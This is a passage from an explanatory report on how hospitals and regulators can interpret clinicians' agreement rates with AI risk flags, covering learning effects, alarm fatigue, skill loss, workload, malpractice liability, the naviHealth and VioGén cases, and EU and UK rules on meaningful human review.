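| Action taken, and when | Whether the response could have altered the outcome |
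| Results on reference cases | Whether a new version makes different errors on the same patients |

The log should record the action separately from the doctor's answer. Yu and colleagues recommend logging the threshold that applied to each case along with the final decision. When a team retires a type of flag, it can keep that flag running in silent mode to track what happens to the patients it would have flagged.

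Reference cases are a fixed set of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. They should date from before the model was in use, so that its flags can't have influenced those outcomes, and developers must never train on them. Each new version of the model scores the same patients before launch.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes a difference easier to detect. Suppose that, among 100 patients who died, the old version flags 80 and the new one flags 70. If each version had been tested on a separate group of 100, chance could easily explain the gap (p is about 0.10). With a single group, the hospital can see that the new version missed 12 patients whom the old one caught, and caught 2 whom the old one missed. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result (p is about 0.01).

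Reference cases become less representative as treatments and patients change. Every year or two, the hospital can add a new set drawn from flags it withheld at random and keep the old set for comparison. It can also run the old version silently alongside the new one for a few weeks after each update. If doctors' acceptance rate for flags that both versions raise stays the same, a change in the overall rate probably comes from the flags that only one version raises.

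## How experience with flags changes experts' answers

An agreement rate can change even if the model, its threshold and its mix of flags stay the same, because experts learn from the flags they see. Doctors who rarely find out whether a prediction came true may judge the model by how often it matches their own opinion. If it often matches, they follow it more readily when unsure, and the agreement rate rises.

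Suppose baseline agreement is 60%, and at first seeing the flags changes the answers of 25% of the doctors who would otherwise have disagreed. The agreement rate is then 70%. If a few months of matches raise that 25% to 40%, the agreement rate rises to 76%, although the model is no more accurate than before.

### Matches as evidence of accuracy

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested this idea in three randomised experiments. Online workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. For each case, the workers read 22 facts about the pair, gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

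In the first experiment, 301 participants began with 20 cases that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly the same way. The model gave this popular answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group. Its accuracy was 70% in every group, because the researchers paired each disagreement where the popular answer was right with one where it was wrong. Nobody told the participants how accurate they or the model had been. All the groups then saw the same predictions for 10 cases that people in the pilot had felt unsure about.

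Participants whose model had matched them more often followed it more on these harder cases. The 100% and 40% groups differed modestly, by 0.34 standard deviations in agreement rate and 0.49 in switch rate. A randomly chosen person from the 100% group would have a higher switch rate than one from the 40% group roughly 64% of the time. Participants whose model had matched them more often also followed it more even when it was wrong, and rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable.

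Estimating the model's accuracy from how often it matched the popular answer would have given 40%, 70% or 100%, when its actual accuracy was always 70%. This method works well for people who are nearly always right when they feel confident. Here the popular answer was wrong in 6 of the 20 cases, and the model that always matched it made the same six errors. Similarly, a doctor who overestimates the risk for frail patients could be impressed by a mortality model that also overestimates it.

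In the second experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. This accuracy figure significantly affected how much they relied on the model afterwards (by 0.39 standard deviations for agreement and 0.32 for switching), but how often the model had matched their earlier answers had no significant overall effect. Among those who saw the 80% figure, people whose model had matched them less often seemed to switch more, though this could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people began to doubt themselves when a model that had often contradicted them turned out to be accurate. A hospital could therefore weaken the loop by showing doctors the model's precision, as long as the figure comes from patients like theirs.

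The third experiment varied how confident people were likely to feel about the cases where the model matched them and the cases where it didn't. Disagreement on confident cases reduced reliance on the model when the matches had also been on confident cases, but made no significant difference when the matches had been on uncertain ones. This could be a problem for inexperienced staff, who may feel sure about few patients and so pay too little attention when the model contradicts them on one of those. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments, because the groups ended up with different match rates and the researchers left out 94 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

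All the participants were laypeople, and doctors may have better reasons for their confidence. However, interviews suggest that clinicians judge models in a similar way.

### Clinicians' experience of two hospital systems

*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers at two Mass General Brigham hospitals. The hospitals used CONCERN, a system that estimates an inpatient's risk of deteriorating and displays a green, yellow or red circle.

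Clinicians mostly judged the system's accuracy by comparing the colour with their own impression of the patient. They trusted the system more when the two matched and less when they didn't. One nurse said that a green circle for a worrying patient could hinder trust. Others were more relaxed about mismatches because they treated the colour as one piece of information among many. Nobody asked for an accuracy figure, but when the interviewer raised the idea, clinicians said it would be helpful.

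With CONCERN, an expert's agreement with a flag is weak evidence that the flag is accurate. The system calculates its score from nurses' records, including what they write and how often they record vital signs, because nurses document differently when a patient worries them. A red circle may therefore partly reflect the nurse's concern, and a doctor who reads the nurse's note and then sees the red circle could easily count the nurse's opinion twice.

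Some nurses had also changed their record-keeping, or said they would, so that the score would reflect their view of the patient. One nurse who tried this found that it didn't always work. If it did work, agreement would rise without anyone changing their mind about a patient. The interviews don't show how common these changes in record-keeping are. Participants also knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, so they may have held back criticism.

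The clinicians who used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, learned how it behaved by watching it with different kinds of patient. Many started using it on the recommendation of a colleague or head of department. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, they suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis. A hospital could provide that experience by telling doctors what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed, so that they could learn from outcomes as well as from whether alerts matched their own judgment.

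### How delaying an alert raises agreement

Henry and colleagues think delaying TREWS alerts until doctors could verify a sign of organ dysfunction probably contributed to clinicians' trust and acceptance. That is plausible, but the hospital used only the delayed version, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would have responded to earlier alerts.

Delaying an alert can also raise agreement because by then doctors can see the same signs and may already suspect sepsis. Suppose a hospital can either send 200 early alerts or wait for a visible sign and send 120. In both cases, 72 of the flagged patients have or will develop sepsis.

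| | Early alerts | Delayed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 120 |
| Doctors would have suspected sepsis anyway | 20 (10%) | 84 (70%) |
| Doctors agree after the alert | 80 (40%) | 96 (80%) |
| Answers changed by the alert | 60 | 12 |
| Precision | 36% | 60% |

The delay doubles the agreement rate but cuts the number of changed answers from 60 to 12. Doctors are no easier to persuade, since a third of those who would otherwise have disagreed change their answers with or without the delay. The delay does spare doctors 80 false alarms. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many of the 60 early changes would have led to earlier treatment for patients with sepsis, and how many would have led to unnecessary treatment.

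A hospital might introduce the delayed version first, let doctors gain confidence in it, and then send alerts earlier. Lu and Yin's results suggest that trust gained on clear cases can carry over to harder ones. But it may do so even if the model is unreliable on those cases, so the hospital should check the early alerts against outcomes before relying on that trust.

### Cry wolf and probability matching

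Repeated false alarms usually reduce agreement, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect and is the subject of a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, designers often set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything dangerous. Most alarms are then false, and operators may respond more slowly or stop responding.

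Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is known as probability matching. The rest responded to all the alarms or none.

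Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Probability matching, which means responding to a random 75% of them, is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, described the strategy of always picking the more likely option to people who had used probability matching in choices for money, and many agreed that it was better.

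The best response also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If overlooking a dying patient is four times as bad as holding an unnecessary discussion, a doctor with no other information should accept every flag when precision is above 20% and reject every flag when it is below that. At a precision of 30%, a doctor who matched probabilities would reject 70% of the flags and overlook most of the dying patients.

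An average can look like probability matching even when most people are doing something else. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, asked 56 students to check products in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. The alarm's precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure. By the second half, the average response rate ranged from about 16% in the lowest group to nearly 100% in the highest two. But 35 of the 56 students either responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. Similarly, a hospital's 50% agreement rate could come from doctors who each accept half their flags, or from some who accept nearly all and others who accept almost none. The hospital should check each doctor's rate before interpreting the average.

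Those students could not check whether an alarm was correct. In a second experiment, participants could check alarms against the underlying data, although this took time away from another task, and the cry wolf effect was much smaller. Doctors can usually check a flag by reading the chart or seeing the patient, so they have less reason to ignore all flags just because many were wrong.

Experts can also learn which flags deserve attention. Suppose a hospital's model raises 500 flags a year for patients with heart failure, half of whom die, and 500 for patients recovering from surgery, 4% of whom die. In the first year, doctors accept 80% of both kinds. The table compares that year with two possible second years. In one, doctors still accept 80% of the heart failure flags but only 10% of the surgical ones. In the other, they lose patience with the model and accept 45% of both kinds.

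| | First year | Doctors become selective | Doctors lose patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 45% | 45% |
| Right flags accepted | 216 of 270 | 202 of 270 | 122 of 270 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 584 of 730 | 248 of 730 | 328 of 730 |

Compared with the first year, the doctors who became selective accepted 336 fewer wrong flags and only 14 fewer right ones, while those who lost patience rejected 94 more right flags. Agreement fell from 80% to 45% in both groups. A manager who saw only that fall might order training to restore trust, which would undo useful learning in the selective group.

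Experts need feedback to learn how accurate a system's flags are. A doctor usually finds out within days whether a sepsis alert was right, but may never hear that a patient died at home three weeks after a mortality flag. Without that news, the doctor is more likely to judge the system by how often its flags match their own assessment.

### Learning to think like the model

Doctors may also start using the model's criteria themselves, such as a blood test result that often accompanies its flags. Their baseline agreement with the model then rises, so the flags can change fewer of their answers.

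Suppose a hospital's doctors gradually adopt the model's way of judging patients, so that over three years their baseline agreement rises from 40% to 80% while their agreement rate stays at 85%. The flags would change 450 answers per 1,000 at first and only 50 three years later. The hospital might mistake this drop for a sign that its doctors have become more independent of the model.

That is good if the criteria are sound, because doctors can then recognise more dying patients even when the system is down. But doctors may also have adopted the model's errors, or stopped paying attention to factors it doesn't use, such as frailty. They would then be less likely to notice when a flag is wrong, and might keep using outdated criteria after the hospital replaced the model. The model's measured influence could therefore fall even as doctors became more dependent on it.

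### Evidence of skill loss

Experts can also become worse at a task if they practise it less or expect a system to do it for them. Several clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed worried about this. One expected many colleagues to "stop assessing" and follow a tool's instructions instead, and had already seen this happen.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that helps doctors find polyps. The researchers counted only procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The share of procedures in which the doctor found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

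The published 95% interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. This may be too narrow, because it is almost the same as the interval calculated by treating the 1,443 procedures as independent, and only 19 doctors performed them. The study also compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change of season or in the kinds of patients who had colonoscopies without AI could account for some of the drop.

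However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, calls the findings on skill loss inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. Colonoscopy is also a visual search, so even a clear result might not apply to doctors who judge the risk of death from a chart.

If doctors do lose skill, baseline agreement can fall because they miss some flagged patients they would once have recognised as high-risk. The flags then change more answers, and a hospital that measures only the flags' influence might conclude that the system has become more valuable. Skill loss could also cancel out the effect of learning the model's criteria and leave baseline agreement unchanged.

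### How asking for an answer can affect trust

Using the "agree" and "disagree" buttons may itself change what doctors think of a model. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested a more demanding kind of feedback. 153 online workers reviewed 90 images in which a simulated system had marked human faces with boxes. All of them said whether each result was correct. Some also had to fix the errors by deleting or drawing boxes, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections.

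Participants who fixed the system's errors trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% during the experiment. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the extra work made the errors more memorable.

The same team's follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), had less clear results. It combined some of the original data with new groups to separate the effect of fixing errors from the effect of believing that the system was learning. According to the abstract, feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. But in the expanded face experiment, with 107 participants, neither effect was statistically significant, although the effect on perceived accuracy came close. The only significant difference was that people who fixed errors had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time.

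Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Participants' trust did not change significantly when they corrected its labels, or when they also chose the words that best explained a label. Honeycutt and colleagues think corrections may do less harm when the right answer is partly a matter of opinion, as it is with the choice of words. Judgments of "high risk" might also be partly a matter of opinion, but the tasks differed in other ways too. For instance, only the text system gave reasons for its answers.

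None of these experiments isolates the effect of the buttons, because even the groups that gave the least feedback had to judge whether the system's results were right. A hospital could measure that effect by randomly assigning some doctors to answer flags and others to receive them without buttons, then comparing the two groups' trust on a questionnaire and their later decisions. It should be especially careful with forms that ask for a reason only when the doctor disagrees, because these, like fixing the boxes, make people spend more time on what they see as the system's errors.

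Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy also changed over time, falling in the face task and rising in the text tasks, although its actual accuracy stayed at 80% in all three of the 2026 experiments. A change in doctors' trust is therefore not reliable evidence that a model has become better or worse.

### Repeating unaided judgements on the same cases

To find out why an agreement rate is changing, a hospital can periodically ask doctors to judge the same set of past patients without seeing any flags. The first round should take place before launch. The set should include flagged and unflagged patients, some who died and some who survived. The doctors should answer the same question they answer for live flags.

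The table gives hypothetical results for a set in which half of the flagged patients died. Each figure is the share of patients doctors call high-risk, at launch and two years later under three scenarios.

| Past patients | At launch | Judgement improves | Doctors copy the model | Skill declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, died | 60% | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| Flagged, survived | 40% | 30% | 70% | 35% |
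| Not flagged, died | 50% | 55% | 30% | 35% |
| All flagged (baseline agreement) | 50% | 55% | 75% | 40% |

When doctors' judgement improves, they recognise more of the patients who died and wrongly label fewer flagged survivors as high-risk. When they copy the model, baseline agreement rises much further, but they also repeat its false alarms and overlook more of the patients it missed. When their skill declines, they recognise fewer of the patients who died, whether or not the model flagged them.

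If the live agreement rate rises while doctors' unaided answers and the mix of live flags stay the same, doctors are probably following the flags more often. To estimate baseline agreement for current patients, the hospital has to weight the unaided results by the live shares of right and wrong flags. With a precision of 30%, the baseline at launch would be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, rather than the 50% that an even mix would give.

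Doctors may remember striking cases, so the hospital can split the set into two similar halves. Half of the doctors judge one half at launch and the other half later, while their colleagues do the reverse. Every case then gets judgements in both rounds, but no doctor sees the same case twice. The hospital should compare only doctors who took part in both rounds, because a change in staff could otherwise look like a change in skill. It would also help if doctors at a similar hospital without the model judged the same cases, since training or new guidelines can change how everyone assesses risk.

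Lu and Yin recommend letting people practise on past cases and telling them how they did, so they learn when their confidence is justified. The hospital should use different cases for practice and for the test, or the doctors will learn the test answers.

A written test can still miss a loss of attention, because doctors who know they are being tested may read each chart carefully even if they have come to rely on the flags during a busy shift. The Polish study avoided this by measuring what doctors found in real procedures. A hospital can do something similar by withholding some live flags at random, where that is safe, and checking whether doctors' unaided decisions about those patients change from year to year.

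## Separating trust from pressure and rubber-stamping

An expert may accept a flag without trusting the model, because rejecting it would take longer, miss a manager's target or look bad in court. Approving flags without examining the case is known as rubber-stamping. An expert can also trust the model and still reject a flag, for instance because nobody is free to act on it. To interpret its agreement rate, a hospital therefore needs to know what consequences experts face for accepting or rejecting a flag.

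### How much effort each answer takes

Some systems let a doctor accept a flag with one click but require a typed reason for rejecting it. Suppose doctors respond to 1,000 flags. They are sure that 600 of the patients are at high risk, sure that 200 are not, and unsure about the other 200. If they choose the easier answer whenever they are unsure, the agreement rate will be 80% on a form that makes accepting easier and 60% on one that makes rejecting easier.

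| Form | Uncertain flags accepted | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers take one click | 100 of 200 | 70% |
| Only rejecting needs a reason | 200 of 200 | 80% |
| Only accepting needs a reason | 0 of 200 | 60% |

The doctors hold the same opinions in all three rows. If they were so busy that they also accepted half of the flags they considered wrong, the second form would produce a rate of 90%. A hospital can measure this effect by randomly assigning doctors different versions of the form and comparing their answers.

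Sometimes clinicians can accept a recommendation by doing nothing, as teams could with consultations in the opt-out palliative care programme described earlier. Clinicians seem to prefer opt-in alerts. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* tested mock alerts that suggested changing a patient's intravenous fluid, and 10 of the 11 clinicians preferred an opt-in version to an opt-out one. The two versions were also worded differently, so the default may not fully explain the preference. But an opt-in alert is better for measurement, because a doctor who ignores it isn't counted as having accepted it.

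A doctor's answer can also depend on the work that follows it. If "agree" commits the doctor to a long conversation with a distressed family, "disagree" is the easier answer, even if it needs a typed reason. BJC reduces this burden by offering to have its own staff hold the conversation.

### Rejecting a flag without doubting the model

Suppose doctors accept 700 of 1,000 flags and give these reasons for rejecting the other 300.

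| Reason | Flags |
|---|---|
| The risk is lower than the model's estimate | 100 |
| The discussion has already taken place | 90 |
| The patient or family doesn't want one | 60 |
| Nobody is free to hold it | 50 |

The agreement rate is 70%, but the doctors agree with the model about risk in 90% of cases, because only the first reason disputes the prediction. If the hospital hired enough staff to hold the last 50 discussions, the agreement rate would rise by 5 percentage points without any change in trust.

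The simplest remedy is to ask the doctor separately whether the patient is at high risk and what the doctor will do. A menu of reasons also helps, but people in a hurry may pick the first option, so the hospital can randomize the order and check a sample of the answers against the chart. A claim that the discussion has already taken place is easy to verify if the doctor documented it.

### Time and workload

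Work pressure can reduce the use of a tool even when its advice is good. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a decision-support tool built on several large language models. In the four-week trial of 1,138 patients, doctors in one unit of a busy emergency department could use the tool while a parallel unit worked without it. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

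Doctors also used the tool less as their shifts went on. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%). If that effect were the same every hour, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but the odds ratio doesn't identify a cause. Late in a shift, doctors may have fewer new patients to ask about, or may already have consulted the tool about their current ones. The decline over the four weeks needs a separate explanation, because doctors were presumably no more tired in the last week than in the first. Doctors also used the tool selectively, with odds of use about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they used it when they expected it to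 be worth the time.

The trial measured doctors' use of the tool, which they were free to ignore, rather than their agreement with it. If a hospital requires doctors to answer a flag before they can continue, a tired doctor can't skip it and has an incentive to click whichever answer closes the window fastest. A heavy workload would then lead to careless answers rather than missing ones. A hospital can check for this by comparing agreement at different hours of the shift, provided it compares flags with similar scores, since patients who arrive at night may differ from those who arrive in the morning.

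### Legal risk for doctors who reject a flag

A doctor who wrongly rejects a flag leaves a record that a computer gave a correct warning. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research into how juries might respond to such a record. The main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Its lead author, Michael Bernstein, also led the chest X-ray pilot described earlier.

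Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two fictional malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

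| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% |
| AI also found nothing, and participants learned how often it misses a bleed | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. Participants were only slightly less likely to side with the patient when the AI had missed it too, but when the AI had found it, the share siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein suspects that people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

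Nobody sues a doctor for correctly rejecting a flag, so juries see only the cases that ended badly. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would therefore accept every flag. With Model A, the mortality model from the earlier examples, that doctor would accept all 1,000 flags even though 700 are wrong, and the agreement rate would be 100% whatever the doctor thought of the model. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists already have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients.

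Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment that tested whether a more careful procedure protects the doctor. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, and the others that the radiologist had looked both before and after. Nearly 75% of the first group thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of the second. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

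The second radiologist followed a two-step workflow, so a hospital that asks for a judgement before showing the flag may also be protecting its doctors. But the scenario doesn't separate the value of looking twice from the value of looking before seeing the AI's output.

### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

The penalty for rejecting an AI's advice depends on what the AI recommended. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice.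 Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table regroups the average ratings from 1,202 American adults by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Giving the dose the AI recommended raised a doctor's score by 0.42 points, whether or not that dose was standard, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who rejected standard advice got neither increase, while one who rejected unusual advice still got the increase for standard care and scored about as well as one who accepted such advice (5.03 against 5.16).

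The study also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it (6.03 versus 5.31). The experiment used one cancer case, and reading a short description is much simpler than sitting through a trial.

If a flag prompts something that guidelines already recommend, rejecting it resembles the lowest-rated combination. The legal risk may be smaller for a mortality flag, since a missed conversation about goals of care is probably harder to sue over than a missed brain bleed. None of these experiments measured whether doctors accept more flags for fear of being sued. Bettelheim notes that courts have also set few precedents on AI and malpractice. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when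 AI products harm patients. If such laws passed and agreement then fell at hospitals that had not changed their models, the drop would be some evidence that fear of lawsuits had been raising agreement.

### A target for following the algorithm at naviHealth

In the United States, naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, including rehabilitation stays in nursing homes. It works for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of one of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. An algorithm called nH Predict estimates how long each patient will need to stay.

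The health news outlet STAT investigated how staff used these estimates. According to a news report about STAT's findings, collected in the AI Incident Database, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm had projected, and narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

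For a single 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. However, the Online Journalism Awards entry for the series calls the 1% an overall target, which suggests that it applied to a group of patients. If a case manager had 100 patients with projected stays of 17 days each, the target would allow 17 extra days on a total of 1,700. One patient who needed 17 more days would use up that allowance unless others went home early. A case manager could therefore believe an estimate was badly wrong for one patient and still have a strong reason to stick to it.

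The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), in an account of the series, adds that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that patients needed more time. STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a case in which a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. The insurer stopped paying two days later. The director also said that the patient had sufficiently recovered, so the citation doesn't prove that the estimate decided the outcome.

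UnitedHealth rejects this account. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps patients and care teams plan. The company's care coordinators, nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve coverage but not deny it. If they can't tell whether a service is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who review each case individually. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

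The two accounts are partly about different things. A physician may sign every denial, as the company says, while a target influences which cases coordinators refer to the physician. People who have the authority to decide also may not feel free to use it.

A target like this can also make the estimates self-fulfilling. Close agreement between estimated and actual stays could therefore mean that the algorithm is accurate, that staff trust it, or that they are afraid to miss their target.

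### The state of the naviHealth litigation

Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. A federal judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case now depends on whether it kept that promise.

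No court has ruled on this yet. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge left the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage for later, but ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records, back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. Those records could show whether a target existed and what happened to people who missed it.

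The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and the algorithm at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase how much the algorithm contributed.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

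### VioGén and the limits on what officers may change

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a partner or former partner who has reported him. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that guides police protection. The officer can raise the level but not lower it.

The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the risk level assigned by the software in about 95% of cases, and *The New York Times* reported the same figure in 2024. Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, so the 95% figure applies to the earlier version and may not hold today.

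Eticas saw the figure as a sign that the software was making the decision in practice. That may be right, but the rule that officers can raise a level but not lower it would produce a high figure even if they thought hard about every case. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, officers consider the level too low in 50 and too high in 100. They can change only the first 50, so the records show 95% agreement although the officers agree with only 85% of the levels.

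The officers also supply the answers the software uses to calculate the level. If an officer is worried about a woman and, whenever a question is in doubt, chooses the answer that indicates more danger, the level may be high enough that the officer has no reason to change it. Some of the agreement would then reflect the officer's own judgement, much as a red circle in CONCERN can reflect a nurse's worry.

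Wrongly accepting a low risk level can have severe consequences. *The New York Times* described a judicial review of the killings of 98 women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. The review doesn't show how often officers should have overruled the system, because it covered only women who had died, and VioGén rates a very large number of women at low risk who are never attacked again. To learn whether officers defer to the software, the police could ask them for their own judgement before they see its rating in a random sample of cases. They could also let officers mark a level as too high even if they can't lower it.

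### How regulators read a high agreement rate

A company may advertise 95% agreement as proof that experts trust its system, but a data-protection regulator may see the same figure as a sign that the experts aren't really deciding. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can't avoid this rule by having an employee approve every output without reviewing it.

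The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system's output and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed it. Reviewers who agree with 95% of an accurate model's flags have done nothing wrong, but their employer needs evidence that they looked at the cases.

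In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency could therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even though the bank made the final decision. By the same reasoning, a very high agreement rate could be used as evidence against the supplier of a risk score as well as the organisation that uses it.

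The ruling concerned loans, and its implications for hospitals are less clear. A flag that prompts a doctor to offer a conversation probably doesn't have a "similarly significant" effect by itself. A flag that leads an agency to cut a person's benefits or investigate a family more plausibly does.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It allows solely automated decisions in more situations, as long as people can learn about the decision, challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Tighter restrictions remain for significant decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so the quality of a doctor's review still matters legally.

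Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically, and can disregard or reverse that output. The Act doesn't set an agreement rate above which oversight fails. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

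### Evidence that experts examined the case

An organisation that has to show that its experts genuinely review flags could start by measuring how long they take to answer. If a chart takes two minutes to read and a reviewer who has never met the patient answers in four seconds, the reviewer can't have read it. But a doctor who has just left the bedside can give a considered answer in four seconds, and one who was called away may appear to have spent an hour thinking. Comparing the same person's times on easy and difficult cases is more informative, because someone who takes equally long over both may be clicking out of habit.

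Access logs can show whether the expert opened the relevant notes or test results before answering. They don't record what the expert learned from a colleague or from examining the patient, and an expert may open a page without reading it. They are most useful for studying reviewers, such as call workers or insurance staff, who have few ways to learn about a case beyond its files.

Written reasons can show whether the expert noticed something specific about the case. A note that the patient has not eaten since Tuesday is more informative than "High risk, agree", which could apply to anyone. The system should ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections, so that neither answer is easier to give. However, reasons are weaker evidence now that a language model can write a convincing one in seconds.

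The most direct test is to insert flags the organisation knows are wrong. Suppose two reviewers each accept 85% of real flags. An auditor adds 40 old cases to each reviewer's queue, 20 with correct flags and 20 with false flags on patients whose charts clearly show low risk.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| False flags accepted | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

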